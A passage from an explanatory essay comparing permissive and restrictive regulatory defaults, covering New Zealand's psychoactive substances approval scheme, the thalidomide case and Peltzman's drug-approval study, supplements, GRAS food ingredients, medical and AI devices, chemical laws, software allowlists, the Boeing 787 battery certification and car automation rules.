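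The Home Office's review concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), published by Transform, a group that campaigns for drug-law reform, interprets the review as an admission of extensive failure. The Home Office has the better case on open sales and adult use. Transform is right that dealers replaced shops and that new drugs kept appearing, but it goes too far in claiming that use by homeless people had not fallen. In one small survey of homeless users in Exeter, the share taking the drugs regularly fell from 61% to 25% in seven months.

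### New Zealand offers approval

Under New Zealand's *Psychoactive Substances Act 2013*, a product is illegal "on a precautionary basis" until a government authority is satisfied that it poses no more than a low risk of harm. Makers must supply the evidence, including clinical trials. The Act also states that low-risk products should be approved, a commitment that British law doesn't make.

Testing takes time, so the government let some products stay on sale in the meantime. About 40 received this interim approval, according to TalkingDrugs' *New Zealand's Regulation of New Psychoactive Substances Doomed to Fail*. This was a form of grandfathering (exempting what was already in use when a new rule began), so the first drugs sold under a law requiring proof of safety had not been through the full tests. *Legal highs* (2015), a post on the economics blog Offsetting Behaviour, quotes an account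 of how little people understood about the harms of the synthetic cannabinoids still on sale.

The authority could withdraw a product if poisons and adverse-reaction data showed more than a low risk. IDPC, a network of drug-policy groups, reports in *U-turn in New Zealand legal highs regulations* (2014) that five products lost approval this way in the first nine months. The New Zealand Gazette's *Revocation of Approvals of Psychoactive Products* (2014) lists AK47, Anarchy and Karma among those withdrawn in January 2014.

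Public alarm soon disrupted this case-by-case method. On 27 April 2014 the minister responsible, Peter Dunne, announced that he would revoke every interim approval. Eleven days later, New Zealand's Parliament did so through the *Psychoactive Substances Amendment Act 2014*, which also ordered a recall. According to the Ministry of Health, the act temporarily stopped officials from processing applications.

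The amendment then made approval almost impossible. It bars the expert committee from considering animal trials when it decides whether a product is safe enough. The only exception is for overseas trials that show more than a low risk, so animal data can only count against a product. A senior health official said afterwards that no product could yet be approved without animal testing.

None had done so when the ministry reviewed the Act, using figures up to 2017. Nobody had applied for a licence to make or sell the products, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *Legal high act failing to meet objectives*. Convictions under the Act rose from seven in 2013 to 172 in 2017, and 99 of the 172 were of Māori. Seizures of synthetic cannabinoids rose from 105 in 2014 to 501 in 2017. The ministry concluded that the Act had not achieved its purpose of protecting health and minimising harm. The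 limits on animal data were still in force in July 2026.

New Zealand therefore never found out whether an approval system can work for recreational drugs. Its law offered approval to any product that met the standard but barred the evidence a maker would need to meet it, so in practice it became a ban much like Britain's.

### Fewer new drugs in Europe

The number of new drugs appearing in Europe each year fell, but it is hard to attribute the drop to either default. The EU's drug agency (EUDA) counts each substance in the year a country first reports it. According to the Home Office review, the count rose from 48 in 2011 to a peak of 101 in 2014, then fell to 98 in 2015, 66 in 2016 and 51 in 2017. In 2025 it was 50, according to the EUDA.

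Britain's ban came too late to explain the peak, and Britain was only one of about thirty reporting countries. The agency suggested that national controls had helped, along with new restrictions and police operations in China, where many of the drugs came from. Those national controls included bans on named substances, bans on families of substances, and blanket bans, so the total can't show which kind worked. The total also depends on what laboratories look for and how many samples they receive.

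The number of new substances is a poor measure of danger. A single new nitazene can kill more people than a dozen new stimulants that few people use. Older substances also stay in circulation, and the agency was monitoring 1,050 of them by 2026, according to Drink and Drugs News' *NPS still being detected in Europe at a rate of one*.

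## How do medicine, food and chemical laws treat products nobody has tested?

New Zealand's scheme for approving recreational drugs never approved one under its full tests, but similar laws have governed medicines for decades. Whether those laws cover a product can depend on the country. Melatonin, a hormone people take to help them sleep, is sold in supermarkets in the United States, where the law treats it as a dietary supplement. In Britain it is a medicine available only by prescription.

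Pairs like this are a poor test of the two defaults, because the regimes also differ in how much evidence they require, how many staff they have and what an injured customer can recover in court. Companies also choose their route. A maker with weak evidence has good reason to pick the route that requires the least, so products on that route may be worse for reasons unrelated to the default.

Authorities with the same default can still disagree about a product. The FDA and its European and Japanese counterparts all forbid new medicines until they have approved them. Larouche and Yu (2025), in *Between Permission and Protection*, describe how the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021, while the other two agencies turned it down. American doctors prescribed little of the drug, partly because insurers hesitated to pay, and its maker discontinued it in 2024.

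### Thalidomide and the sixty-day clock

The American drug law of 1938 required companies to apply to the FDA before selling a new drug and show that it was safe. An application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA intervened, though officials could extend the period to 180 days. The law therefore forbade new drugs by default but allowed them if the FDA did not act in time. Companies had filed 13,000 applications by 1962, according to the FDA, or about ten a week.

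In September 1960 the FDA received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. It gave the application to Frances Kelsey, its newest reviewer, because her supervisors expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. It was only the second application she had handled, according to *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), an article by the Washington public broadcaster WETA. Kelsey found the evidence inadequate and told the manufacturer, Merrell, before the 60-day review period ended. Merrell sent more material, which restarted the 60 days, and she objected again. In early 1961 she read a report of nerve damage in British patients and began asking whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. By the end of that year, doctors abroad had connected it with severe birth defects. More than 10,000 babies worldwide were affected, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

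Under the old law, thalidomide stayed out of American pharmacies because an FDA official, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly objected. If she had not objected in time, Merrell could have begun selling the drug in November 1960, a year before anybody identified the harm. In 1962 Congress reversed the rule that let a company sell a drug if the FDA didn't object. The FDA now had 180 days to decide, and a drug stayed off the market if the agency missed the deadline.

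Requiring the FDA's explicit approval before a drug could be sold would not have protected everyone from thalidomide. Merrell had already given the drug to more than a thousand American doctors to try on their patients, and the 1938 law barely regulated such trials. The 1962 amendments required companies to submit their plans for clinical trials to the FDA, which could change or stop them. They also required companies to prove that a drug worked, whereas the old law had required them to show only that it was safe.

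The new law might not have stopped thalidomide by itself. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian research group, argues that the FDA would probably have approved the drug eventually, and quotes two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who wrote that the 1962 amendments "would still not have kept thalidomide off the market". Their argument is based on animal tests and is a fair one, since most rats and mice do not show the birth defects that thalidomide causes in humans.

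This criticism applies to the tests, however, and not to the silence rule. Kelsey's objections worked because they left time for evidence to arrive from countries where people were already taking the drug. If silence forbids a drug, such evidence has longer to arrive, even when the official doesn't know what to wait for. But Americans benefited from this delay because patients in other countries had been harmed first. If every government had waited as the United States did, nobody would have learned of the harm from European patients, and the first large group of users would have been somewhere else.

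### Peltzman counts the missing drugs

Delay also keeps good medicines from patients, and the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the harm in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs built on a single formula that nobody has sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

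The number might have fallen without a new law, so Peltzman built a model of how many drugs companies would otherwise have introduced. He assumed that they want a certain number of formulas on the market and introduce new ones to close the gap:

nₜ = k(Nₜ* − Nₜ₋₁)

Here nₜ is the number of new drugs in year t, Nₜ* is the number of formulas companies would like to have on the market, and Nₜ₋₁ is the number introduced by the end of the previous year. Nₜ* depends on earlier prescription sales and spending on doctors, since a bigger market justifies more research. Peltzman fitted the model to the years 1948 to 1962 and estimated k at about 0.67, so companies closed roughly two-thirds of the gap between Nₜ* and Nₜ₋₁ each year.

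He then fed in the figures for the years after 1962, and the model predicted 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than companies introduced. Over eight years, the gap came to about 200 drugs. The United States also fell behind Britain, going from 1.13 new drugs for every British one in 1960–61 to 0.52 in 1966–71.

A missing drug is a loss only if it would have worked, and Congress had meant to get rid of ineffective drugs. Peltzman therefore compared the benefit patients lost by going without effective drugs with the money they saved by not buying useless ones. He concluded that the loss was much larger, and put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. The result held when he used experts' assessments of the drugs instead of market data.

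The estimate has several weaknesses:

- The model rests on 15 annual observations. New drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The model attributes almost all of that earlier fall to market conditions, but a model fitted to so few years can match the past and still predict badly.
- Thalidomide frightened doctors and companies as well as Congress. Some of the caution after 1962 might have come without the law.
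- The 5–10% figure leaves out the law's effects on drug safety, which Peltzman examined in a separate study.
- Congress changed the silence rule, the standard of proof and the control of trials together, so the estimate cannot show how much of the loss came from any one of them.

American law already required an application for new drugs before 1962, so Peltzman measured the effect of making a restrictive default much stricter. Most of the extra cost probably came from requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked.

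Larouche and Yu reply more generally that somebody has to find out whether a new product is good or bad, whatever the default, and that this costs money. An approval requirement makes the company pay for testing before sale, whereas without one, patients and doctors find out later through injuries and wasted treatment. On this view, only the part of the testing cost that exceeds what society would otherwise have spent finding out is a loss. This accounting is right, but it does not answer the complaint about delay, because a patient who dies waiting for a good drug gains nothing from better information later.

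After the 1962 amendments, the FDA had the National Academy of Sciences review drugs that had entered the market since 1938 on proof of safety alone. The FDA eventually judged more than 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective. These were mild false acceptances, since most of the products were not dangerous, but patients had paid for them and some had presumably gone without a better treatment.

Later economists have continued to study Peltzman's question. Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, finds that faster approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". Larouche and Yu consider it an open question whether the approval system worked under pressure in the case of the vaccines or a government set it aside in a crisis. A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website describes policymakers' "exceedingly chilly reception" of early studies of whether drug control was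 too strict.

### How long approval takes now

The FDA now aims to decide most applications for drugs with new active ingredients within ten months of accepting the file, or six months if the drug would be a major improvement on existing treatments. Before accepting a file, the agency takes up to two months to check it. These are performance targets that the agency agreed to in return for fees from the industry. Unlike missing the old 60-day limit, missing a target does not put the drug on sale.

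Most of the wait for a new drug comes before the FDA's review. Laboratory work, animal studies and several phases of human trials take many years, and a company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Halving the review would save a few months of a process that often lasts more than a decade. Larouche and Yu point out that American and European laws now extend patents to compensate for some of this time, which restores some of the companies' lost profits but doesn't help the patients who were waiting.

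They also describe a subtler harm, in which companies learn which products pass the tests and choose their research accordingly. The tests suit mass-produced drugs that work for most people, and are a poor fit for treatments that help only a small group or that doctors would adjust for each patient. These treatments don't appear among the rejections because companies never develop them far enough to apply for approval.

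### Supplements may go on sale first

The FDA applies much weaker rules to dietary supplements such as vitamins, herbs and melatonin. Under a 1994 law, companies may sell supplements without approval, and the FDA must show that one is unsafe before removing it from sale. Companies don't have to notify the FDA about ingredients already on sale by October 1994. For a newer ingredient, a company must normally send the FDA its evidence of safety 75 days before selling it. If the FDA does not answer, the company may go ahead, much as drug makers could before 1962.

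Regulators can be slow to act under this arrangement. The FDA proposed limits on ephedra, a herb sold for weight loss, in 1997, after reports of heart attacks and strokes, but did not ban it until 2004. By then the agency had received reports linking it to more than 150 deaths. It was harder for the FDA to build a case because these reports did not prove that the herb caused each death.

Weak control before sale can also leave buyers with a product that doesn't match its label. Pieter Cohen and colleagues tested 25 brands of melatonin gummies in 2023 and found that the amount of melatonin ranged from none to more than three times the amount on the label. British patients with a prescription are better protected against such errors, because manufacturers of medicines must prove that they can make each batch to the same standard. Americans can get melatonin more easily and cheaply. Nobody has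 shown that the American rules produce worse sleep or more injuries overall, and a fair comparison would have to account for who takes melatonin in each country and why.

### Food ingredients that makers declare safe

American food law forbids new additives by default until the FDA approves them, but it has a large exception. Since 1958, companies have been able to use an ingredient without approval if qualified experts generally recognise it as safe (known as GRAS). Congress presumably meant the exception for ingredients such as vinegar and baking powder. However, the company itself decides whether an ingredient qualifies and doesn't have to tell the FDA, so nobody has a complete list of the ingredients that have entered food this way.

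Under most restrictive defaults, the authority at least learns that a product exists, because it receives an application. When a company decides that an ingredient is GRAS without telling the FDA, the agency may first learn of the ingredient when people fall ill. In 2022, about 400 Americans reported illness after eating a frozen lentil dish. The suspected cause was tara flour, a high-protein ingredient from the seeds of a South American tree. Two years later, the FDA concluded that tara flour did not meet the GRAS standard.

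On 10 August 2026 the FDA proposed a rule that would make companies report their decisions that an ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). HHS, the FDA's parent department, calls the proposal a "major reform in national food policy" in its fact sheet. Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that a company would still decide for itself whether an ingredient is GRAS and could sell it while the agency reviewed the notice. The FDA would take up to 45 days to check that the notice was complete, then generally reply within 180 days, with two possible extensions of 90 days each. The reply could therefore come up to a year after the review began, when the ingredient might already be on sale.

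The proposal would end the secrecy but keep the permissive default. It would still help, because officials can look into an ingredient only if they know about it, and a company that has to publish its reasoning may be more careful. A notice would count only once the FDA accepted it for filing, as the law firm Haynes Boone points out, so a company could not comply by submitting an empty form.

For one year after the rule took effect, a company could register an ingredient it was already selling without sending the safety data. It would only have to describe the ingredient's use and show that sales had begun. The FDA would publish the entry without checking that the ingredient was safe. This is another example of grandfathering, although the agency could ask for the full evidence later.

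It is also unclear whether the FDA has the power to make the rule. In 2016 the agency acknowledged that it lacked "express statutory authority" to require notices, and it now relies on powers it says the law implies. National Law Review's *FDA’s Proposed GRAS Rule* notes that the plan could still change after public comments, which were due by 9 December 2026. A final rule would take effect 60 days after publication, and companies would then have 18 months to comply.

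New York's legislature had gone further and passed a bill that would have barred the sale of many such ingredients unless their makers had filed a report and the state had published it. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NY Governor Vetoes State’s Food Safety And Chemical Disclosure Act* (2026). One of her reasons was that the federal government was already acting. If the FDA's rule fails in court, both the federal and state requirements will be delayed.

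### Devices that resemble earlier devices

The FDA offers a shorter route to market for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale. The new device must have the same purpose as the older one and either use the same technology or raise no new kinds of safety question. Its maker often doesn't need to run a clinical trial. The company can't sell the device until the FDA agrees that it is equivalent, so the default is still to forbid it. But the FDA is judging how similar the two devices are, and may never directly assess whether the new one is safe.

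The older device may have reached the market by resembling something older. Many of these chains of comparison lead back to devices that were on sale before Congress began regulating this market in 1976 and that nobody had to test. Each device in a chain can be equivalent to the one before it without being equivalent to the first. Suppose each new version of an implant has a wall 5% thinner than the last. Each change looks minor, but after 20 of them the wall has 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of its original thickness. A reviewer who compares only the last two versions would miss the total change. A company can also combine the cup from one device with the stem from another, creating a device that no patient has ever used.

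The FDA allowed the ASR XL hip replacement, which had a metal ball that moved inside a metal cup, onto the market as equivalent to earlier hips. In 2013, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the chain of equivalence claims behind it through 95 devices and more than five decades, back to early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had largely abandoned. Its maker, DePuy, recalled the ASR hips in 2010, after about 93,000 patients had received one. Roughly one patient in eight needed another operation within five years, often because metal debris had damaged the surrounding tissue.

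The recall shows how a restrictive default can let an untested product through when products can join the approved list by resembling those already on it. The route also gives companies a reason to keep new products close to old ones. But one recall does not show that the route is worse than full approval. Most devices that use it are less risky than a hip joint, and full trials for every new thermometer model would cost far more than they could save.

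### AI devices and changes approved in advance

Nearly all medical devices that use AI have taken the equivalence route. They made up 1,195 (96%) of the 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's list in July 2025, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The list had grown to 1,614 devices by September 2026, from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports that about three-quarters are for radiology. Such software might mark a possible tumour on a scan.

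Software of this kind improves when its makers train it on more data, so having to seek approval again for every significant update would be especially costly. In 2022 Congress let companies ask for approval of future changes along with the device itself. The document that describes them, called a predetermined change control plan, has three main parts:

1. A list of the changes the company intends to make.
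2. The method it will use to develop and test each one, including the results an update must achieve before release.
3. An assessment of the risks and benefits of the changes and of how the company will control the risks.

For example, a company might sell a program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays from two brands of scanner. The program's plan might allow the company to retrain it for three more brands, provided that it still finds at least 95% of the collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images. The company would not need a new application to release an update that finds 96%, but it could not release one that finds 93%. Adding pneumonia detection would require a new application because the plan doesn't cover it.

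The plan is a small permissive exception within a restrictive regime. It speeds up only the changes that the company can foresee and describe. The law also limits drift by requiring any company that wants to show its own device is equivalent to the X-ray program to compare it with the version the FDA authorised, not an updated one.

As of September 2026, the list included no device that uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist. Such systems can produce an almost unlimited range of answers, so it is hard to find an earlier device to compare them with or to list their future changes. The FDA asked in a 2026 discussion paper how to test them before they reach patients and how closely to monitor them afterwards. Anyone can already describe symptoms to a general-purpose chatbot, whose maker generally needs no approval if it does not offer the chatbot as a medical device. The restrictive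 default holds back products that companies openly sell for diagnosis, but it has less effect on how much medical advice people get from AI.

### Chemicals: from silence as consent to a required decision

The rules for industrial chemicals used to be even more permissive than those for supplements. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 chemicals already on the market stay there without any testing. A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days in advance, and could begin production if the agency did nothing. The company did not have to test the chemical first, and the EPA estimated that only about 15% of notices included any health or safety data.

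The EPA could order tests, but it usually had to show first that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which is hard to do without tests. Banning a chemical was even harder. In 1989 the agency tried to ban most uses of asbestos, which was known to cause cancer. Two years later, a court struck down most of the ban because the agency had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to control the risk.

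In 2016 Congress stopped treating the EPA's silence as permission to produce a new chemical, as it had done with the FDA's silence on new medicines in 1962. The EPA must now rule on each new chemical before production starts, either finding that it is unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk or imposing restrictions. If the EPA misses its 90-day deadline, the company may get its fee back but still has to wait. GAO reported in 2023 that the EPA had finished these reviews within 90 days less than 10% of the time since 2017. Under the old rule, companies could have started producing most of those late chemicals while the EPA was still reviewing them.

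For old chemicals the default stayed permissive. They remain on sale while the EPA evaluates at least 20 high-priority chemicals at a time, taking about three years for each. Some 40,000 chemicals are in active use, so reviewing them all at that minimum rate would take around 6,000 years. Most will never need a review, but the difference in treatment is perverse. A manufacturer can go on using an old chemical that nobody has tested, yet must wait for a decision on a new one that may well be safer.

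The European Union treats old and new chemicals more equally. Its REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, follows the principle of "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, with more data required for larger quantities. Companies had until 2018 to register the last of the old substances, and by then they had registered more than 20,000.

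| Law | Chemicals already on sale | New chemicals | If the authority does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1976 | Stay on sale untested | 90 days' notice | Production may begin |
| US, 2016 | Stay on sale while the EPA evaluates a few at a time | Need a positive finding | The company must wait |
| EU, 2007 | Companies must supply data by a deadline | Companies must supply data before sale | Production may begin, normally after three weeks |

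The European rule requires companies to submit data, but lets them proceed if officials don't object. Registration means that the company has filed the required documents, and officials check only some of them in detail, so a dangerous substance can be registered and legal. Since 2016, the American rule has required officials to make a decision on every new chemical, but they may have to do so with little data. Comparing these two laws doesn't show which default protects people better, because Europe also has separate powers to restrict hazardous substances, and harm from chemicals can take decades to appear.

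Both regimes have struggled with replacements. Bisphenol A (BPA), used in hard plastics and heat-sensitive receipt paper, can imitate the hormone oestrogen. When customers and governments turned against it, many manufacturers switched to bisphenol S, a close relative, and could truthfully label their products "BPA-free". Laboratory studies have since found that bisphenol S has similar hormonal effects. The European Union restricted BPA in receipts from 2020, and manufacturers of receipt paper switched to bisphenol S there too. They could do so because a restriction on one named substance works as a denylist, even within a regime that requires data from everyone. When the EU banned BPA from food packaging in 2024, it also covered other bisphenols that officials had classified as hazardous, but that part of the ban excludes any relative they have not yet classified.

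## Why do engineering rules often forbid by default, and how do they admit new designs?

Engineers often forbid by default because of how people discover mistakes, regardless of how dangerous a particular product is. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the standard argument in 1975, in a set of eight principles for protecting information on shared computers. One of these, fail-safe defaults, is that nobody should have access to anything unless a rule grants it. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

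### Which mistakes people notice

Suppose a hospital administrator forgets to update the list that controls access to patients' computer records. If the list names the people allowed to open the records, she might leave off a new nurse, who will soon complain. If it instead names the people who are barred, she might leave off a porter who resigned last month. He can still read the records, and nobody complains because everyone else can work as usual.

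Saltzer and Schroeder also pointed out that designers of a large system will not think hard about every file, so they wanted the neglected files to start out closed. They thought a designer should have to argue for giving access, and that looking for reasons to refuse it was the wrong frame of mind for security work.

The argument works only for access the administrator forgets to grant. If she mistakenly gives the nurse access to the payroll as well, nobody is likely to report it. Staff who change jobs often collect permissions this way, so an approved list can slowly become almost as permissive as having no list. Another of the eight principles, least privilege, addresses this by limiting each user and program to the access its work requires.

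The argument also assumes that people know what they have lost. The nurse knows which record she cannot open, but a patient does not know about a drug that no company developed, which is why Peltzman needed a statistical model to estimate how many drugs were missing. A restrictive default's mistakes are harder to see in medicine than in computing, so the principle doesn't automatically carry over.

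### Firewalls

A firewall controls the traffic between computer networks, for instance between an office and the internet. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), written for the US standards agency NIST, recommends blocking all traffic that the organisation has not expressly permitted. The reason given is that computers, programs and networks change too often for a list of forbidden traffic to keep up. Choosing which addresses to block is slow and error-prone, partly because an unwanted sender's address often changes.

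An approved list is also much shorter than a list of forbidden items when nearly everything is unwanted. Under IPv6, a newer system of internet addresses, the range assigned to one organisation can contain trillions of invalid addresses and only a few valid ones, so nobody could list the invalid ones one by one.

Most organisations set looser rules for outgoing traffic than for incoming traffic, because their staff need programs and websites on millions of outside computers. Blocking too much also causes problems. Some administrators block every message of a type called ICMP, because attackers can use these messages to map a network. But computers also use ICMP to report faults, so blocking it makes the network slower and its problems harder to diagnose.

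Scarfone and Hoffman advised organisations that had not yet adopted IPv6 to block all of it, including IPv6 traffic carried inside the older IPv4. Because this would also stop an organisation from testing technology it would probably need later, they proposed letting the administrator open the firewall to IPv6 for authorised testers only.

### Lists of approved programs

Antivirus software traditionally uses a denylist, which blocks programs already known to be harmful and lets everything else run. A program written yesterday to attack one company may therefore get through. An allowlist would stop it, because only approved programs can run. In *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, also written for NIST, Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015) consider allowlists significantly more effective against unknown threats.

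Recognising an approved program is difficult. The strictest method uses a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. If an attacker alters the file, the code changes and the computer refuses to run the file. But the code also changes when the maker fixes a security flaw, so the computer may refuse the repaired version until somebody adds it to the list.

Administrators can reduce this work by making entries on the list broader. They can approve everything from a particular publisher, but then old versions of its programs will run too, including those with known flaws. Approving every program in a certain folder takes even less effort, but it is safe only if attackers cannot put files there.

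Many organisations also name a "trusted updater", whose files join the list automatically. This keeps software current but lets whoever controls the updates decide what joins the list. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in an update to network software from the company SolarWinds. The update carried the company's genuine signature, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it.

Organisations relax their allowlists mainly because of this upkeep. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that large organisations need dedicated staff to maintain an allowlist, and that a badly run one will keep employees from programs they are entitled to use. Some products put unknown programs on a "graylist" and ask the user whether to run them, which is quick but leaves the decision to someone who may only want to get on with their work. Products can also run in audit mode, which lets every program run and records what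 would have been blocked. The guide recommends starting in this mode to find mistakes in the list before they stop anyone working.

The guide strongly recommends allowlists for high-risk computers but calls them generally impractical for homes and small offices, where nobody manages the machines centrally. For ordinary company computers, it advises weighing the security against the disruption. NIST's catalogue of security controls also includes both defaults. SPARTA, a security database, reproduces the "allow-all, deny-by-exception" control. STIGViewer's *Authorized Software — Allow-by-exception* marks the opposite control, "deny-all, permit-by-exception", for moderate- and high-impact systems. Companies now face a similar choice when they decide which actions to permit an AI agent.

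### Approving an aircraft that the rules did not foresee

In the United States, a new type of airliner cannot enter service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves its design by issuing a type certificate to the manufacturer. The manufacturer proposes how it will show that the design meets each safety rule, then carries out the tests and analyses. FAA engineers review the results, although the agency delegates much of the checking to qualified staff at the manufacturer. Each aircraft built to the design then needs its own airworthiness certificate.

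Regulators write aircraft safety rules for the designs they know. If a new design has a "novel or unusual" feature that the rules do not adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra rules for that feature on that model. These conditions must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. The agency publishes a draft, invites comments and issues a final version, which the manufacturer must satisfy along with the other rules that apply.

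Boeing applied for approval of its 787 airliner in March 2003, and the aircraft needed several sets of special conditions. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) on crashworthiness covered how the carbon-fibre fuselage would protect people in a crash. Another set covered the lithium-ion batteries, which store a lot of energy for their weight but can catch fire. Boeing planned to use them as the main battery and for the emergency lights, the flight controls and the auxiliary power unit (APU), a small engine that supplies electricity when the main engines are off.

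The FAA's general battery rules dated from 1965. It had added rules for nickel-cadmium batteries in 1977 and 1978, after a rise in fires and failures, so for that technology regulation had followed the accidents. For lithium-ion batteries the agency tried to act first. It had little experience of them in airliners but knew of problems in mobile phones and electric vehicles, and the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) on the battery set nine requirements. These included:

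- The cells must stay at a safe temperature and pressure during any foreseeable charging or discharging.
- The design must rule out self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature or pressure.
- Explosive or toxic gases must not build up to hazardous levels in the aircraft.
- The heat from a short circuit must not endanger the structure or essential systems.
- The charger must prevent overcharging, and the battery must disconnect automatically if it overheats or fails.

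The FAA also applied its rules on flammable fluids to batteries, which it had never needed to do before because the liquids in older aircraft batteries do not burn. This is an example of the problem Bennett Moses describes, in which a new technology makes an assumption behind a rule false.

The only comments came from the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union. It asked the FAA to require a way for the crew to put out a battery fire in flight, and later stressed that preventing fires mattered more than reacting to them. The FAA replied that its conditions were meant to prevent such fires, and issued them unchanged five months after publishing the draft.

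### The 787 battery fails

The 787 entered service in October 2011. On 7 January 2013, workers found smoke and flames coming from the APU battery of a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. The passengers had already left, and the only injury was a minor one to a firefighter. Nine days later, a main battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 flight, which made an emergency landing in Japan. The FAA then grounded the American 787s, and other authorities grounded theirs. The FAA had not grounded an entire airliner model since 1979.

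Boeing had estimated that a battery cell would release its contents about once in 10 million flight hours, according to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the report of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents. It happened twice before the 787s in service had flown 52,000 hours. At Boeing's rate, the expected number of such events in that time was

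52,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0052

If failures were independent, the chance of two or more would have been roughly 0.0052² ÷ 2, or one in 74,000. Two failures are too few to give a precise rate, but enough to show that the estimate was badly wrong.

The Boston fire began with a short circuit inside one cell. That cell overheated, and then the other seven did too. Boeing's analysis had not considered that an internal short circuit could lead to overheating in the other cells. GS Yuasa, the manufacturer, had not tested the battery under the most severe conditions possible in service, and the version it tested differed from the final design. The NTSB also found that inspections at GS Yuasa's factory could not reliably detect debris or wrinkles inside the cells, which can cause short circuits.

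The FAA's conditions already prohibited what happened, since the second requirement in the list above rules out uncontrolled overheating. The FAA had done reasonably well at writing rules for a new technology, and the failure came when Boeing had to prove that the battery complied. The NTSB, quoted by FlightGlobal, blamed Boeing for not designing the battery to limit the worst effects of an internal short circuit, and the FAA for failing to notice this during certification.

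In April 2013 the FAA let the American aircraft fly again once they had a modified battery inside a steel enclosure, with a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. Boeing's modifications were meant to stop one failing cell from setting off the others. The first design had relied on fires being extremely rare. The enclosure protects the aircraft even if a fire starts, which is closer to what the pilots had originally requested than to the FAA's answer.

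Boeing should still have needed approval. Without that requirement, the company would have had no legal duty to analyse battery failures in advance, and there is no reason to think its analysis would have been better. But the approval depended on test assumptions that neither Boeing nor the FAA had enough experience to judge. Control after the fact then limited the harm, because airlines had only about 50 of the aircraft, the failures were impossible to miss, and the FAA could ground the American aircraft within a day of the second failure.

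### Cars: self-certification and type approval

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards, and carmakers certify that their own cars meet them. They can sell a new model without prior approval, including any features that no standard covers. The agency buys some cars from dealers to test and can order a recall if it finds a defect. In the European Union, an authority in one member country must approve each type of car before anyone can sell it, and the other countries then accept that approval.

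Adaptive headlights reached European roads first, even though the American system sounds much better suited to new features. These lights keep the upper beam on and dim only the part that would dazzle another driver. Audi was selling them in Europe by 2013. In the United States, the headlight standard required separate upper and lower beams, each within fixed brightness limits. An adaptive beam mixes the two and fits neither description, so carmakers sold some American customers the same lamps with the feature switched off.

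Toyota asked NHTSA to change the standard in 2013. The agency proposed a change in 2018, Congress ordered it in 2021 to finish the rule, and adaptive headlights became legal in February 2022. Manufacturers still could not simply switch on the European version, because the American rule has its own track tests and glare limits. The delay probably reduced safety. In 2019 the American Automobile Association found that European adaptive headlights were up to 86% better at lighting the road than American low beams.

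Supervised automated driving followed the opposite course. These systems steer, brake and accelerate while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. No American safety standard covers the automated steering itself, so a company can add it to cars already on the road through a software update. In October 2020, Tesla gave a small group of American drivers a version of its system that could handle city streets. In November 2022, it made the system available to every North American customer who had paid for it. The system is now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

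European rules tightly restricted automated steering. For example, they limited how sharply a car could steer itself through a bend. An international regulation on driver assistance, in force since September 2024, allows more, but it did not cover everything Tesla's system does. At the end of 2025, no European Union authority had approved the system for ordinary customers, although the first American drivers had received it five years earlier and Tesla had spent more than a year testing it with the Dutch vehicle authority.

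A carmaker in this position can use Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation, which covers technologies that are incompatible with existing rules. The company must explain why its technology doesn't fit the rules and provide test results showing that it is at least as safe and protects the environment at least as well. A national authority can then grant a provisional approval valid only in its own country, though other countries may accept it. Approval for the whole EU requires authorisation from the European Commission.

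It is hard to say whether the American head start prevented more deaths than it caused. In April 2024 NHTSA reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, apparently played a part. By then Tesla had recalled more than two million cars to strengthen the warnings that keep drivers attentive. In October 2025 the agency began investigating Full Self-Driving in about 2.9 million cars after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights. The reports included 14 crashes.

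Such counts do not show whether drivers would have crashed less often without the system. Tesla publishes figures in which cars using it crash less often per mile, but they measure the software together with a human who can take over, and drivers choose when to switch it on. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, compared insurance claims and crash reports for other manufacturers' cars with and without partial automation. It concluded in 2024 that there was little evidence that such systems prevent crashes. European drivers may therefore have lost little besides convenience, but the evidence is too weak to be confident.

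For both features, the outcome depended less on who certifies the car than on whether an old rule happened to cover the feature.

### Building codes

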